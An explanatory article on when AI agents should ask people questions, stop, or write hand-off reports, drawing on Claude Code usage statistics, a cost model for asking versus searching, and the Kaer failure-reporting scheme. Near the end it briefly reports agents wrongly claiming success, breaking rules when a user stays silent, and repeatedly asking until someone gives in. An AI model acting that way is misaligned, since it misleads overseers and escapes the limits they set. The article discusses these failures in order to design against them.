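|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
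| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was too slow, had frozen or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A quarter of Claude's stops are for vague requests or missing credentials, where the agent clearly needs something from another person. Asking someone to choose between approaches may be just as necessary, or the agent may have been able to decide for itself. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The study counts only the questions Claude asked, so it can't show how often Claude should have asked and didn't.

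Users who had completed about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. If 17% of these interruptions were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, users stopped about one turn in a hundred for that reason. Some of those turns were probably loops, but the figure includes slow runs that were making progress and excludes loops that nobody was watching.

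By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer checking every action and instead watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. These users may also have adjusted the default to their taste, or taken on harder tasks that need more intervention.

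A user who approves every command will probably notice when a stuck agent proposes the same one for the third time, but a user who has switched approvals off will notice only if they are watching.

### Several agents and one person

A person who runs several agents at once can't watch them all and has to divide their attention among the agents' questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models this situation. Each agent needs one missing piece of information to finish. In each period, it can search existing records for the information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working. The person is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. Each period in which an agent remains unfinished adds a penalty, as does each search, question and answer, and the aim is to minimize the expected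 total.

It might seem that an agent with other work to do can afford to postpone its question. The model shows that more independent work can be a reason to ask sooner. In one of the paper's examples, the person is available half the time. An unfinished period, a question and an answer cost 1 each, and a search costs 0.1. There is a 50% chance that the records contain the information, and a single search settles whether they do. The expected costs are:

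| Remaining independent work | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

For an agent with no other work, searching first costs 1.1. The search fails half the time, and the agent then needs a question, an average wait of two periods and an answer, which adds an expected cost of 0.5 × 4 = 2. Asking first costs slightly more because the agent may ask a question it doesn't need.

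One period of remaining work adds 0.5 to the expected loss from searching first, because the agent still has to do the work after a successful search. It adds only 0.25 if the agent asks first, because the agent can work while the person answers and needs an extra period only if the person is away and the search succeeds. Asking first therefore has the lower expected loss, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

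The saving in this example is small, and asking becomes the better first step only if the chance of finding the information in the records is between 42% and 52.5%. The effect on the number of questions holds more widely. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra period of work raised the expected number of answers from the person in at least 88% of the settings examined.

The example also depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question if a search succeeds. If it had to stop searching once it asked, asking first would cost 4.0, so the agent should search first even with work remaining.

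When several agents need help from one person, the best question to answer first depends on which other tasks are waiting. For example, task A might be urgent and the information it needs probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its information is probably not there. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task that only the person can resolve is also waiting, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search the records, because that agent will probably find the information without help, leaving the person free for the third task.

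The researchers developed a rule that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% above the best possible. That average was 18% lower than for always asking and 29% lower than for searching once before asking. They also tested the rule with agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and chose suppliers for purchases. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searches had a high cost, the rule's cost was 11% lower than that of a version that ignored competition between questions. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks.

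In all of these cases, the agents know exactly what information they lack. The GPT-6.1 Sol agents never misjudged whether a document contained the missing information, but each knew from the start which requirement was missing. The agents in HiL-Bench had to discover the gaps themselves and often didn't.

### What a hand-off report should contain

An agent that asks for help or stops should leave a report that lets someone else continue. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a structured version for systems in which a planning model divides a task among several agents. An agent that can't finish its part selects one or more failure conditions from a fixed list. It also writes a progress report with the facts it established and their sources, what it ruled out, and where it stopped.

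The list has 13 conditions, each with suggested repairs. Five of them show how the type of failure affects what should happen next:

| Condition | When it applies | First suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault | The same request could succeed later | Run the step again |
| Access denied | A login wall or refusal that retrying won't clear | Name another route or an archived copy |
| Instruction underspecified | Two readings would give different results | Revise the instruction |
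| Information not found | The agent searched every source it can reach | Narrow the target or name another source |
| Constraints unsatisfiable | The agent established that no result meets the requirements | Relax or rephrase a requirement |

The last two are easy to confuse. If an agent had reported POV-Ray 2.2 as unavailable after trying one dead host, it would have presented a failed search as proof that the file couldn't be found anywhere. If it had reported "information not found", the user would have known that another source might still have the file.

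A label alone often gives too little information. To protect the planner from malicious agents, Kaer shows it only the condition and passes the progress report only to the same agent when it retries. Mallick and colleagues compared this with a version in which the planner reads a free-text explanation of the failure, running 14 tasks five times each on three models. With free text, the completion rate was higher on GPT-5.6 Sol (74% versus 64%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (51% versus 41%), but lower on GPT-5.6 Terra (60% versus 66%). On the tasks that Kaer failed, the planner typically needed a detail that the label omits, such as the location of the missing data.

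The label also depends on the agent's diagnosis, which can be wrong. In the CompCert run, the agent blamed a slow environment, so it might have reported a temporary fault, for which the first suggested repair is to try again. Kaer limits the damage with a repair budget, which ends the task after a fixed number of failures. Kaer can't help when an agent wrongly reports success, because it has no reported failure to repair.

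A report to a person can include both the type of failure and the details. It should begin by saying that the task is not done, and it should end with the one thing the reader needs to provide or decide. For the CompCert run, it could have read:

> CompCert is not compiled. The environment stops every command after 120 seconds, even `echo hello`, so the fault is in the terminal, not the build. Requesting a longer wait made no difference. No command has succeeded, so there are no partial results to keep. Someone with access to the environment needs to repair the terminal, and then the build can start from the beginning.

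If the agent changed any files, it should also list them in the report and say which changes are incomplete. Otherwise, the next person may mistake half-finished work for a working version.

### When nobody replies

While its question is unanswered, an agent can continue with anything that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also keep looking for the answer itself. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, an agent with no other work should search again as long as

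q × (η + w/a) > c

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η the cost of an answer from the person, w the cost of each period of delay and c the cost of a search. The average wait for the person is 1/a periods. In the paper's example, with the person available half the time, the agent should give up searching after five failures. If the person were available only one period in twenty, the same formula would give eight. A tenfold increase in the expected wait justifies only three more searches, because each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer.

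The model doesn't include the option of acting on a guess, but a real agent can do so when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose its best guess has a 70% chance of being right, redoing the work would mean a loss of 4, and waiting for a reply means an average loss of 2. The expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is less than 2, so it is better to proceed. The agent has to state the assumption prominently in its report, because the user can't correct a mistake they don't know about. Guessing is a bad choice when there are many possible answers, as in HiL-Bench, or when the action is irreversible.

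Agents should not treat a user's silence as permission to break a rule, though they may do so, as the runs with a silent user in the NAVER study showed. A refusal should also stay in force. When a user denies Kaer extra access for a repair, Kaer blocks the same request for that failure, so the agent can't keep asking until someone gives in.

Once the agent has finished the work that doesn't depend on the answer and further searches are no longer worthwhile, it should end the run with the hand-off report. Repeating the question every few minutes would be another loop, costing money and distracting the person being asked. A harness that saves the run can resume it when the reply arrives.
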